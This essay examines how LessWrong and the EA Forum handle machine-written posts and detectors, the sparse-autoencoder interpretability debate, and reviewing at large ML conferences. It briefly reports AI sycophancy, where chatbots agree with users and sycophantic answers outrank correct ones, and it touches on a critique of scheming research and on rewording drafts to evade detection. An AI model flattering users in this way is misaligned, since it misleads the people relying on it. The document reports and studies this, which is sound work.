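Most of the extra submissions never reached readers. The 507 posts accepted in February 2026 averaged 18 a day, compared with 15 in October 2025. If moderators also rejected a dozen machine-written posts a day that month, such posts made up about two-fifths of all submissions.

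Many of the mid-2025 submissions came from people who believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such ideas, and all of them suggested LessWrong. ChatGPT also suggested the Alignment Forum. LessWrong may therefore receive far more of this material than its size would predict. Restrictions elsewhere could add to it, since SocArXiv paused AI papers partly to encourage their authors to find other outlets, according to Cohen.

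By early 2026 fewer people were reporting awakenings, and more were describing months of machine learning experiments done with ChatGPT. Their posts used interpretability terms and sounded plausible at a glance, but the writers usually didn't explain why the experiments should interest anyone. They often said that they weren't experts and that they had tried in good faith to check the work. Moderators disagreed about whether a couple of the posts were legitimate.

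Machine-written submissions that report a small experiment and admit uncertainty are a much harder problem for novices than the posts about AI awakenings were. An honest beginner's first project also fits that description, and a moderator who has only a minute may not be able to tell it from a machine-written one.

### LessWrong's rules

LessWrong adopted its first policy on LLM writing in March 2025. Authors could use a model as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could include raw output in a labeled collapsible section if the post made sense without it.

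A later note barred first-time authors from including any LLM text. The policy allowed AI agents to post without a human partner only if they had little-known information and good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

The moderators refused to make exceptions for people with disabilities or people writing in a second language. One user with a high score on an English test said that avoiding grammar mistakes without an LLM was very hard, and that the rule would shut out good ideas from other cultures. A moderator replied that it was sad the rule affected people unequally, but that the team couldn't investigate each person's reasons, and that readers often gave up on such prose even when the grammar was correct. Another non-native speaker objected to being included in the complaint, and suggested risking a few errors or asking a person to read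 the draft.

In practice, the style rule amounted to a ban. The team acknowledged in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that it had enforced the rule fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. That announcement, in March 2026, introduced the labelled blocks for LLM output. It also extended automatic rejection to established users and lowered the detector score above which the site rejects a post. The detector ignores text inside the blocks. Authors who have used a model heavily but stand behind every sentence can ask the moderators for permission to leave the blocks out.

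The moderators don't trust authors to make that decision alone, because they had found people surprisingly bad at judging whether a model's edits still said what they meant. High-karma users made this mistake too, though less often than new ones. One moderator would have preferred a stricter policy, because he thought more than three-quarters of LessWrong's users were wrong to give LLMs a significant part in their writing.

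The rules cover who wrote the text but not who did the research. Commenters brought up a post about solar storms that the site had featured, whose author had used LLMs in the research. An expert had since judged its plasma physics "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the post conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, although he still thought its main point was fine. Another commenter said it mattered far more to know whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had written the sentences. That commenter is right about the spread of weak findings, because an unchecked claim misleads people just as much when a person writes it.

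### The EA Forum's labels

Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, rejected a ban because some authors find LLMs very helpful and some readers don't mind the results. They also decided against leaving everything to votes, because many machine-written posts look worth reading and readers lose time before finding that they contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

The first version of the policy, in May 2026, lasted eight weeks and required authors to disclose LLM writing at the top of a post. Tremlett acknowledged that this was partly meant as a slight deterrent to drafting with a model. Some people who had used a model only for research, or not at all, added disclosures they didn't need. Others submitted low-effort machine-written posts with a note claiming they had edited them substantially.

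Since 3 July 2026 the forum has scanned every post with Pangram, a commercial detector. If Pangram finds enough machine-written text, the forum labels the post as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The thresholds are lenient, so some posts with a little LLM text get no label. Authors can see the result while drafting and can dispute it. The moderators also move low-quality posts off the front page, whoever wrote them, and say that wholly machine-written posts are nearly always low-quality.

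| | LessWrong, from March 2026 | EA Forum, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels LLM text | The author | The detector |
| Unlabelled LLM text | Automatic rejection above a threshold | Not applicable, since labels are automatic |
| Fully machine-written first post | Very unlikely to appear | Can appear, usually off the front page |
| Comments | Same definition of LLM output | No automatic label, disclosure welcome |

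LessWrong's approach assumes that readers would waste too much time, or leave, if they had to sort the submissions themselves. It depends heavily on the accuracy of the moderators and their detector, because a good post they reject loses nearly all its readers. The EA Forum's approach assumes that readers want different things and will use a label to decide what to read. Its mistakes harm authors less, since a wrongly labelled post remains available.

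After the labels appeared, a daily reader still complained that the full list of new posts had 15 to 20 entries a day, mostly from brand-new users and mostly with a single upvote. The reader wanted to encourage real newcomers but found that a long, complicated post with no upvotes was usually machine-written. Even reading the titles was tiring, and the label appeared only on the post itself, not on the list.

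Another user saw nothing wrong with some of the posts the reader objected to. This user worked more than 60 hours a week, wrote slowly, and often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it. The hostility towards LLM writing had put them off sharing ideas. The head of the forum's team also gave an example of a high-quality post that had begun with two people dictating detailed thoughts to a model. Both sides describe real problems, but the forum could easily address the complaint about the list by showing the label there too.

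### Filtering by origin or by content

Shortly before LessWrong introduced its blocks, one user argued that the site should judge posts by their content, not by how they were produced. Academics were already using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write respectable social science papers, and alignment research might be next. Someone who spent weeks guiding a model to a good result would then also have to persuade people to read a post with the same label as the junk. The user feared that such people would take their work elsewhere, and suggested giving trusted users a kind of credit that they would lose by posting junk.

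A moderator replied that the rules don't restrict using LLMs for research. The moderator thought models had probably done much of the work behind a recent empirical post by Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known alignment researcher, and was happy with that, but said a person should write up the result or lend it their reputation. The moderator also thought models couldn't yet produce useful alignment research on their own, or at least not so cheaply that an expert's time checking it would be the main cost. When they could, the first examples would probably come from AI companies, which have no trouble getting attention.

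The last part of this reply is the most outdated, because models have become much better at research since March 2026, and outsiders can use them too. The first part still holds. A few hours of writing is little extra work for a finding that took weeks, and it gives readers someone who can answer questions about the finding.

Whether to filter by origin depends mainly on how many machine-written posts are good. If one in 50 is good and judging a post by its content takes 20 minutes, moderators would spend nearly 17 hours to find each good one. If one in five is good, they would spend 100 minutes. A blanket rule makes sense at the first rate but would be wasteful at the second. LessWrong could estimate the actual rate by fully reading a random sample of detected posts every few months.

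Some readers do think less of a post because of the label. One commenter was glad that the blocks were unobtrusive, because authors would use them freely and he would then know whom to ignore. Nanda expected to treat a block as a sign that the text was probably junk. Another commenter thought it unfair to give the same label to posts by Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who writes with LLMs, because the commenter had always found them valuable.

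The same debate produced a small, accidental test. A LessWrong user argued that readers want a sign of quality and that an AI label isn't one. The user asked why the site should welcome a MATS fellow's heavily machine-assisted post but not an outsider's. To show how useful models were, the user had Claude Opus 4.6 condense the argument and posted both versions. Two readers, one of them a moderator, found the model's version empty and the original interesting. After rereading them, the user agreed and accepted "substantially AI" as a stand-in for low quality for now. This is weak evidence about quality because the readers knew which version was which. It is better evidence that authors overrate such text at first glance, since the user changed their mind despite wanting the opposite result.

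Another commenter saw a problem for beginners. LessWrong has accepted some weak posts by students because feedback helps them improve. Machine-written posts may soon be as good as these, and any standard low enough to admit the students would then also admit many posts whose authors learn little from comments. The commenter proposed a high standard for the main site and a separate channel for students. Novices would still get feedback but would lose many of their readers, and someone would have to check that the people using the channel were students.

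### How often the detector is wrong

LessWrong's moderators also consult Pangram, so both forums depend on the same detector. The EA Forum's team used it privately for two months and found it "remarkably accurate", but the team could check the scores only against its own judgement and what authors said. Neither forum's policy cites a study of how often Pangram marks human writing as machine-written.

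Individual reports differ on how often detectors mistake human writing for machine-written text. An EA Forum commenter had the impression that Pangram rarely flags human writing, but was unsure how much machine-written text it misses. A newcomer to LessWrong said that detectors rated three of their own papers 55 to 70% likely to be machine-written, and mentioned independent estimates of false positive rates as high as 10%, whereas vendors claim less than 1%. This doesn't tell us much about Pangram, because the newcomer used two other detectors, QuillBot and GPTZero.

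If people write 500 acceptable posts a month, LessWrong would wrongly reject 5 of them at a 1% error rate and 50 at a 10% rate. LessWrong could easily estimate its own rate by running Pangram's detector on posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when people wrote almost all posts unaided. The estimate might be too low if Pangram trained the detector on some of those posts. People who have since picked up a chatbot's phrasing, and those who write in a second language, would need a separate test.

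Missed cases are harder to count, because a machine-written post that escapes detection looks like an ordinary one. In spring 2025 a moderator wrote that telling the two apart had become much harder within a month or two, and expected it to become unworkable before long. The EA Forum's experience in mid-2026 suggests that software can still distinguish them in typical submissions. But the software misses work like Nanda's four posts, which scored zero despite substantial help from an LLM. Skilled authors who edit carefully can evidently use a model as much as they like without being flagged, so the detector mostly catches people who use one carelessly. That may be a good outcome for a forum trying to protect its readers' time, even though the forum still can't reliably tell which posts a model helped write.

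Karma voting doesn't reliably filter out machine-written posts that the detector misses. One moderator saw obviously machine-written posts reach about 20 points, above the median of 16 for other people's posts before Inkhaven. As early as March 2023, a user posted a machine-written critique of an idea in alignment theory as an experiment, and it received some upvotes.

### AI tools for screening research

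The safest time to use AI for reviewing is before submission. One LessWrong user asked a model how an alignment researcher with a different outlook would respond to a draft. The draft got much better, and the user decided not to publish it yet. If many beginners did this, moderators would see fewer posts with obvious holes, and it would take no expert time. The user also proposed that the site supply a standard prompt for this, including an instruction not to flatter. That instruction is important because many people in the 2025 queue had come to the site after a chatbot agreed with them.

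Moderators are also likely to automate more of their own work. One said in 2025 that the burden of vetting was already too high to avoid automation, and a user expected the site to eventually have AI grade posts for quality instead of looking for machine-written text. On the EA Forum, a commenter advised a tired reader to have an LLM pick out the promising new posts. Tremlett thought readers might one day want to know, before opening a post, that an AI had checked it.

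Such graders would need to withstand people trying to get past them. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, describes AI as a possible remedy for the crisis in peer review, but one with its own problems. A forum would be an easy target because an author can run a draft through a similar model repeatedly until it passes. The EA Forum's preview already allows this with labels. Although it helps honest authors catch mistakes before publication, others can use it to keep rewording a draft until the label disappears.

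An AI reviewer that only reads the text also can't verify that the author ran the experiment. LessWrong's moderators were divided in 2026 over polished accounts of experiments. An agent that reran the author's code could check whether the experiment was run, and this would take very little of the moderators' time. The moderators would still have to decide whether the experiment was worth doing, which many of those posts had failed to explain.

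## Interpretability research and the spread of weak findings

A moderator can judge a post's prose in a minute, but other researchers may need years to find out whether its result is true. Alignment's best-documented example comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Sparse autoencoders became one of the field's most popular tools from 2023. Starting in 2025, several groups compared them with simpler methods, and they did much worse than their early reception had suggested. Trainees wrote one of the most damaging comparisons, while many of the hopeful claims had come from leading AI companies.

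### Why interpretability attracted trainees

A beginner can do real interpretability experiments with little money. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each autoencoder for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* in about 12 hours on a single data-centre chip. Many projects need no training, because Google DeepMind has released a large set of trained autoencoders, and the website Neuronpedia hosts descriptions of their features. Free teaching material is plentiful, and experiments give quick results.

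Mentors were also willing to take on newcomers. Neel Nanda once supervised nine people at the same time through MATS, according to The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. The demand for supervisors also drew in established academics. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by the language researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on the field's attractions: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

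Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, senior people are largely responsible for so many novices working on the same topic.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An LLM turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. An obvious way to interpret them is to check what makes each neuron, a small unit inside a layer, respond, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, another responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

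The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or pattern across many numbers. The activations x for a piece of text would then be a weighted sum of these directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here each f is the direction for one concept, and each a is that concept's strength, which is zero for almost all concepts at any one time.

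A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to recover the directions. Its encoder converts x into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature by a direction and adds these up to rebuild x. During training, researchers penalise the autoencoder for rebuilding x inaccurately and for using too many features. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features to describe 2,304 numbers, with between 80 and 320 features active at once.

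A researcher, or more often an LLM, then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it, for example as "legal terminology". Nobody has a list of the network's true concepts to check the labels against, so researchers relied on indirect measures, mainly how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations and how sensible its features looked.

### From a forum post to the largest models

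In 2022, Lee Sharkey posted an early report on autoencoders to the Alignment Forum, with "interim research report" in its title. In 2023, a preprint by Cunningham, Sharkey and three co-authors reported highly interpretable features in language models, and so did an Anthropic team led by Trenton Bricken. The features covered subjects such as DNA sequences and legal language. Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. The startup Goodfire used it to steer Meta's Llama 3. Its *understanding and steering llama 3* described autoencoders as the most successful tools of their kind so far.

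The forums also carried an early warning about autoencoders. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction made a model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside the field didn't realise this, partly because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-4, basically agreed. So did Nanda, though he thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do accurately and still guessed that autoencoders could be useful. Expert readers had therefore checked and broadly accepted the criticism, but it appeared in a short informal comment that later researchers could easily miss.

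### Tests against simple classifiers

By early 2025, researchers had published many improvements to sparse autoencoders. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found only three studies in which the method had helped with a practical task, and two in which it hadn't. Through the MATS programme, they ran a much larger test on probing, in which a simple classifier uses a network's activations to predict something about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. If autoencoder features match the network's own concepts, they should help the classifier learn from scarce or messy data.

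The team collected 113 datasets and five standard methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, then tested whether having autoencoder features available as well would improve results. For each dataset, the team chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, so that a lucky test result could not decide which method was used.

With plenty of data, the procedure chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders did not improve average performance when data were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. They also did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French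 translations, where guessing would score 0.5.

Anthropic researchers reported in October 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed simpler ones. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. Anthropic had used a single dataset, and autoencoders won on only 2.2% of the MATS team's datasets. The Anthropic researchers had also given their autoencoder probes each feature's highest value anywhere in a text, but compared them with probes that used a poor summary of the raw activations. When the MATS team used the same method on 60 datasets, the autoencoders' win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% against a better baseline that also used the whole text.

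The trainees nearly made a similar mistake. One autoencoder feature led them to discover that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, which looked like a success for the method, but they later found that logistic regression could identify the errors too. Proper baselines overturned some of their early conclusions, which a beginner in a hurry could easily have posted.

Autoencoders may still be useful despite these results, because they might find a concept nobody had thought of, whereas training a probe requires already knowing which concept to look for. But the team also compared eight autoencoder designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement at probing over that period.

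### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features each autoencoder found. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four leading designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction was therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder had found the right features.

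Autoencoders with some parts kept random scored nearly as well as fully trained ones when both were trained on real language models.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the readability score, one LLM described a feature and another used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated it. The editing test was, for example, to make a model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

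The partly random version that did best overall could still learn quite a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a learned component as large as 0.6. When the directions were completely fixed, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, although probing scores barely dropped. Training therefore does improve autoencoders, but readable features and good probing scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

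Even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can yield features that look interpretable. A write-up listing a dozen such features therefore establishes very little without a random baseline, whether a beginner or an expert wrote it.

The researchers who ran these tests, from HSE University and other research institutes, had proposed their own improved autoencoder in 2025. They described the results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

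Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also published negative results on practical tasks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Smith and five colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had shifted over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. Engels had co-led the MATS study, and within ten months after it appeared he had helped write the strategy of a leading company's team.

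### A dispute about the founding evidence

The tests of 2025 and 2026 mostly challenged autoencoders as a solution to superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged the case for superposition itself in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped create that case while at OpenAI, and he argues that he and others misread the evidence.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car information there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. They published no other example, and he knows of none. He also now explains the neuron that responds to both cats and cars as detecting a V shape common to both.

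Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion to old designs and weak tools. After making ordinary improvements to Inception v1's design, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer, where he had once found almost none interpretable. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative responses) have one main role. OpenAI's automated study in 2023, which he started, had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He also found that autoencoders mostly rediscovered existing neurons, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026).

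Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one role. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

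Other researchers tested parts of the argument within weeks:

| Study | Main result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's technical companion | Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised a Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9% | One model, and Cammarata is a co-author |
| Anthropic study | Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer | The same neuron can contribute to unrelated facts at different times |
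| Test of 23 open models | Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number | Measures how many neurons matter, not whether people can read them |

The first of these, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also found that written descriptions of neurons could be used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because most random passages are unrelated to the subject described. But the paper included a baseline of random directions, the kind of check that many early autoencoder papers needed.

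*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, gives Cammarata some support from outside his company. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, not just what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the name John for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer. The neuron's output is easy to describe even though the two subjects are unrelated.

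The third study makes Goodfire's figure look less general. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each model needed when all were allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Explaining one of the largest model's predictions would therefore mean reading far more neurons. The post tested an essay that people were debating widely, but in its first days on LessWrong it had 1 point and no comments, so karma did little to help readers find it.

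This dispute isn't settled, but either outcome would be evidence against the idea that novices are the main source of influential errors. If Cammarata is right, well-known researchers misread a founding example, and others built on it for about six years. If he is wrong, an established researcher has just given a weak finding a very large audience.

### Did later papers mention the corrections?

A year after Kantamneni and colleagues found just two negative results for autoencoders on practical tasks, Korznikov and colleagues cited the original 2023 claims alongside ten works on the method's limitations. But they were writing a critique, so they had good reason to cite other critiques. A harder test is whether researchers who simply use autoencoders mention the negative results. One could take 100 papers from 2026 that cite the 2023 claims, count how many also cite a correction, and check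 which conclusions would fail if the features weren't real.

The method was still in wide use. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap said that most interpretability tools were based on learned features, such as those from autoencoders, or on other directions in a network's activations, and that few used neurons. Continued use isn't necessarily a mistake, since a tool can help researchers explore a model even if its features aren't the model's true concepts.

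Work that corrects a newer claim can also keep an older one as an assumption. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes an experiment on artificial data built on the assumption that superposition is real. If Cammarata is right about superposition, that experiment tested autoencoders on a problem that trained networks mostly don't have. The paper's comparisons with partly random autoencoders used real models, so they don't depend on the assumption.

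Corrections also came at very different speeds. Open models and autoencoders helped the MATS team challenge Anthropic's October 2024 result within about four months. The car and dog example appeared in a 2020 paper, and its co-discoverer withdrew his interpretation in 2026. By then people had long treated the example as standard background and had little reason to examine it again.

### Notable work by trainees

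*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is strong evidence that training programmes can produce valuable corrections, but it wasn't an ordinary beginner's project. Its two lead authors were at MIT, and Engels had already led two papers on related questions in 2024. Nanda was the main senior author, and two other experienced researchers advised. The correction therefore used some of the expert time that the field needs for reviewing.

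Shone did the Anthropic neuron study as part of the Anthropic Fellows programme. *Anthropic Fellows*, a recorded talk, connects the programme with the discovery of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. For example, a "teacher" model told to like owls produces text that has nothing to do with owls, and a "student" model trained on that text comes to prefer owls too. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, also lists the discovery among his papers, so the fellows didn't make it alone.

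A later MATS project helped explain the effect. In two open models, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a single vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Some trainees had helped discover a surprising result and others worked out part of the mechanism, which is the kind of progress that advocates of a larger field hope for.

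MATS also claims some credit for a 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with their users. The paper found that people and the models that score answers during training sometimes rate a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Meg Tong, the MATS fellow, was one of 19 authors. A programme deserves only part of the credit for such a paper, though a trainee with a famous mentor may still have contributed substantially.

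These are also the successes that programmes and mentors choose to publicise. They show that novices can contribute to excellent work, but not how often they do.

### The charge of rediscovery

The academic language researchers who accuse interpretability trainees of reinventing old methods also complain that the trainees don't engage seriously with the main academic venues. The history of autoencoders partly supports the charge of reinvention. Kantamneni and colleagues trace the general technique, dictionary learning, to academic work on language from 2018 and 2021, before Sharkey's forum post.

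Academics had also published relevant warnings. *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018) tested an earlier kind of interpretability method on networks with randomised weights. In 2021, other researchers showed that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset used to study it. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the older theory of dictionary learning already gave reasons to expect good reconstructions from the wrong features.

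Researchers might have used strong baselines sooner if they had known this literature better. But that criticism applies at least as much to the established teams at AI companies that evaluated autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations. Trainees usually learn which papers matter from a mentor, and the MATS team did cite the older work.

The complaint about venues is weaker here. At least four of the ten critical works cited by Korznikov and colleagues appeared at leading machine learning conferences, including the MATS team's paper. Cunningham and Sharkey's 2023 preprint also became a conference paper. But these are a small group of successful papers, and the complaint may be fairer for the many short projects that are never submitted anywhere.

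Repeating an old method on newer models is wasteful mainly when the author thinks the method is new and so misses its known problems. Knowing about them could have improved the project.

### Scheming and the ape-language studies

Critics have also accused experienced alignment researchers of using poor controls. The 2025 critique of scheming research that Transformer quotes compares that research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Several teams taught apes to sign and reported the beginnings of language. One of the researchers, Herbert Terrace, later studied videotapes of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

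The 2025 paper argues that people worried about dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, much as ape-language researchers did with apes' signs. The paper takes the risk of scheming seriously and calls for stronger evidence for that reason. Most of the work it criticises came from a community that had already argued that human-level AI was near. An influx of beginners can't explain such errors, and experience may make them worse if it comes with a strong commitment to one view.

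Shared beliefs among researchers don't prove that any particular scheming result is wrong. A critic still has to show that the model's behaviour has a simpler explanation, for example by changing the instructions or adding a control condition. Kantamneni and colleagues did the equivalent for autoencoders, which is more persuasive than a general warning about groupthink.

The main claims in this history and the people who challenged them are as follows:

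| Claim | Made by | Challenged by |
|---|---|---|
| A car and dog circuit shows superposition | Olah, Cammarata and co-authors | Cammarata |
| Autoencoder probes slightly outperform simpler ones | Anthropic researchers | Kantamneni and colleagues, through MATS |
| High scores show that autoencoders find real features | Many groups | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Behaviour in tests shows that AI systems scheme | Mostly established alignment researchers | Critics who drew the comparison with ape language |

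No claim in the table came mainly from novices, and trainees led one of the challenges, so it is hard to argue that weak findings are mainly a novice problem. The table doesn't show that novices are more reliable, because people check famous claims far more often than obscure ones. A beginner's faulty result may go uncorrected because nobody used it.

To compare the two groups fairly, a researcher could select, say, 30 autoencoder write-ups each by novices and established researchers, regardless of how well known the write-ups are, and rerun each experiment with a simple classifier and a partly random autoencoder as baselines. The share of conclusions that held up in each group would measure reliability, and citation counts would show how far the failed conclusions had spread.

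## Machine learning conferences and arXiv

A large inflow of beginners could be a problem for conferences as well as forums, even though conferences send most submissions to several reviewers before deciding whether to accept them. Reviewing takes experienced people, and the leading machine learning conferences now receive more than ten times as many papers as in the mid-2010s. Their organisers have kept better records than those who run the alignment forums, and have twice had separate committees judge the same papers.

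### Submissions and reviewers

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three leading general machine learning conferences. A paper at one of them counts for about as much in machine learning as an article in a good journal does in other fields.

| Conference | Early count | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 1,678 (2014) | 4,856 | 9,467 | 21,575 | – | – |
| ICML | 1,037 (2015) | 2,473 | 4,990 | 12,107 | 24,661 | – |
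| ICLR | 67 (2013) | about 1,000 | 2,594 | about 12,000 | about 20,000 | about 60,000 |

ICML's 2026 figure comes from *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026). ICLR's last three figures come from the programme committee of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. Papers submitted to ICLR 2027 in autumn 2026 outnumbered those from all the conference's earlier years combined, according to a post by Denny Zhou that Hiemstra (2026) shared.

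AI tools can't explain most of the earlier growth, since submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between 2014 and 2020, before LLMs could write a passable paper. ICLR's organisers attribute some of the recent growth to AI systems that produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't check the claims in them. Competition for jobs also pushes established researchers to publish more.

The number of NeurIPS reviewers has kept pace with submissions. The conference had about 1,500 reviewers in 2014 and 20,518 in 2025, or roughly 0.9 per submission in both years. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people will handle a paper. The program chairs had to choose more area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, from people who had nominated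 themselves, so more area chairs were new to the job. Reviewers' experience is harder to track, and the report gives no figure for students or first-time reviewers.

Size caused other problems too. NeurIPS used to rely more on reviewers' bids for the papers they wanted to review, but some people had formed rings to review each other's work or set up fake accounts. The chairs shifted towards automatic matching, which probably introduced its own mistakes. They also noticed reviewers raising a score just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or criticizing the paper in private.

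Inexperienced reviewers can write good reviews. For *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues had 134 junior researchers write a trial review, picked 52 of them for ICML 2020 and guided them through the process. Senior committee members rated their reviews higher than those of the regular reviewers. The 52 were the best of a group of volunteers, and somebody had to read the trial reviews to select them, so the result doesn't justify recruiting beginners at random. It does suggest that some of the newcomers who add to the reviewing load could also help with reviewing.

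NeurIPS now accepts too many papers for one person to read, even though its acceptance rate has barely changed. It accepted 24.7% of submissions in 2014 and 24.5% in 2025, but the number of accepted papers rose from 414 to 5,290. At ten papers a day, the 2014 papers would take six weeks to read, and the 2025 papers would take almost a year and a half.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided their reviewers into two committees and gave both of them a random 10% of the submissions. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger conference. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

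| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 39% | 35% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share if both had decided at random | 74% | 77% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but mostly on which to reject. In 2014 both committees rejected 101 papers, both accepted 22, and only one accepted the other 43. About half of an accepted list would therefore change if a different committee chose the papers.

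Agreement between review committees didn't clearly fall as the conference grew. The share of accepted papers that a second committee would have rejected rose by only about one percentage point, while submissions increased more than fivefold. But the 2014 experiment was small, so the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 15. The data rule out a collapse in agreement but not a moderate decline. They also predate the doubling of submissions between 2021 and 2025 and the arrival of machine-written papers.

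Committees can also agree without having high standards. Two inexperienced committees could both be fooled by an impressive-looking theorem, and the experiment would record this as a success. For a more independent measure, Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations for rejected papers that came out elsewhere, but not for accepted papers. They concluded that reviewing had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's value, but the pattern fits the experiment, where most of the agreement was about rejections.

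Conferences could respond to growth by accepting a smaller share of papers. Readers would have less to read, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found that greater selectivity would make acceptance decisions more arbitrary. The committee would have to choose among the better papers, where its judgement is least reliable.

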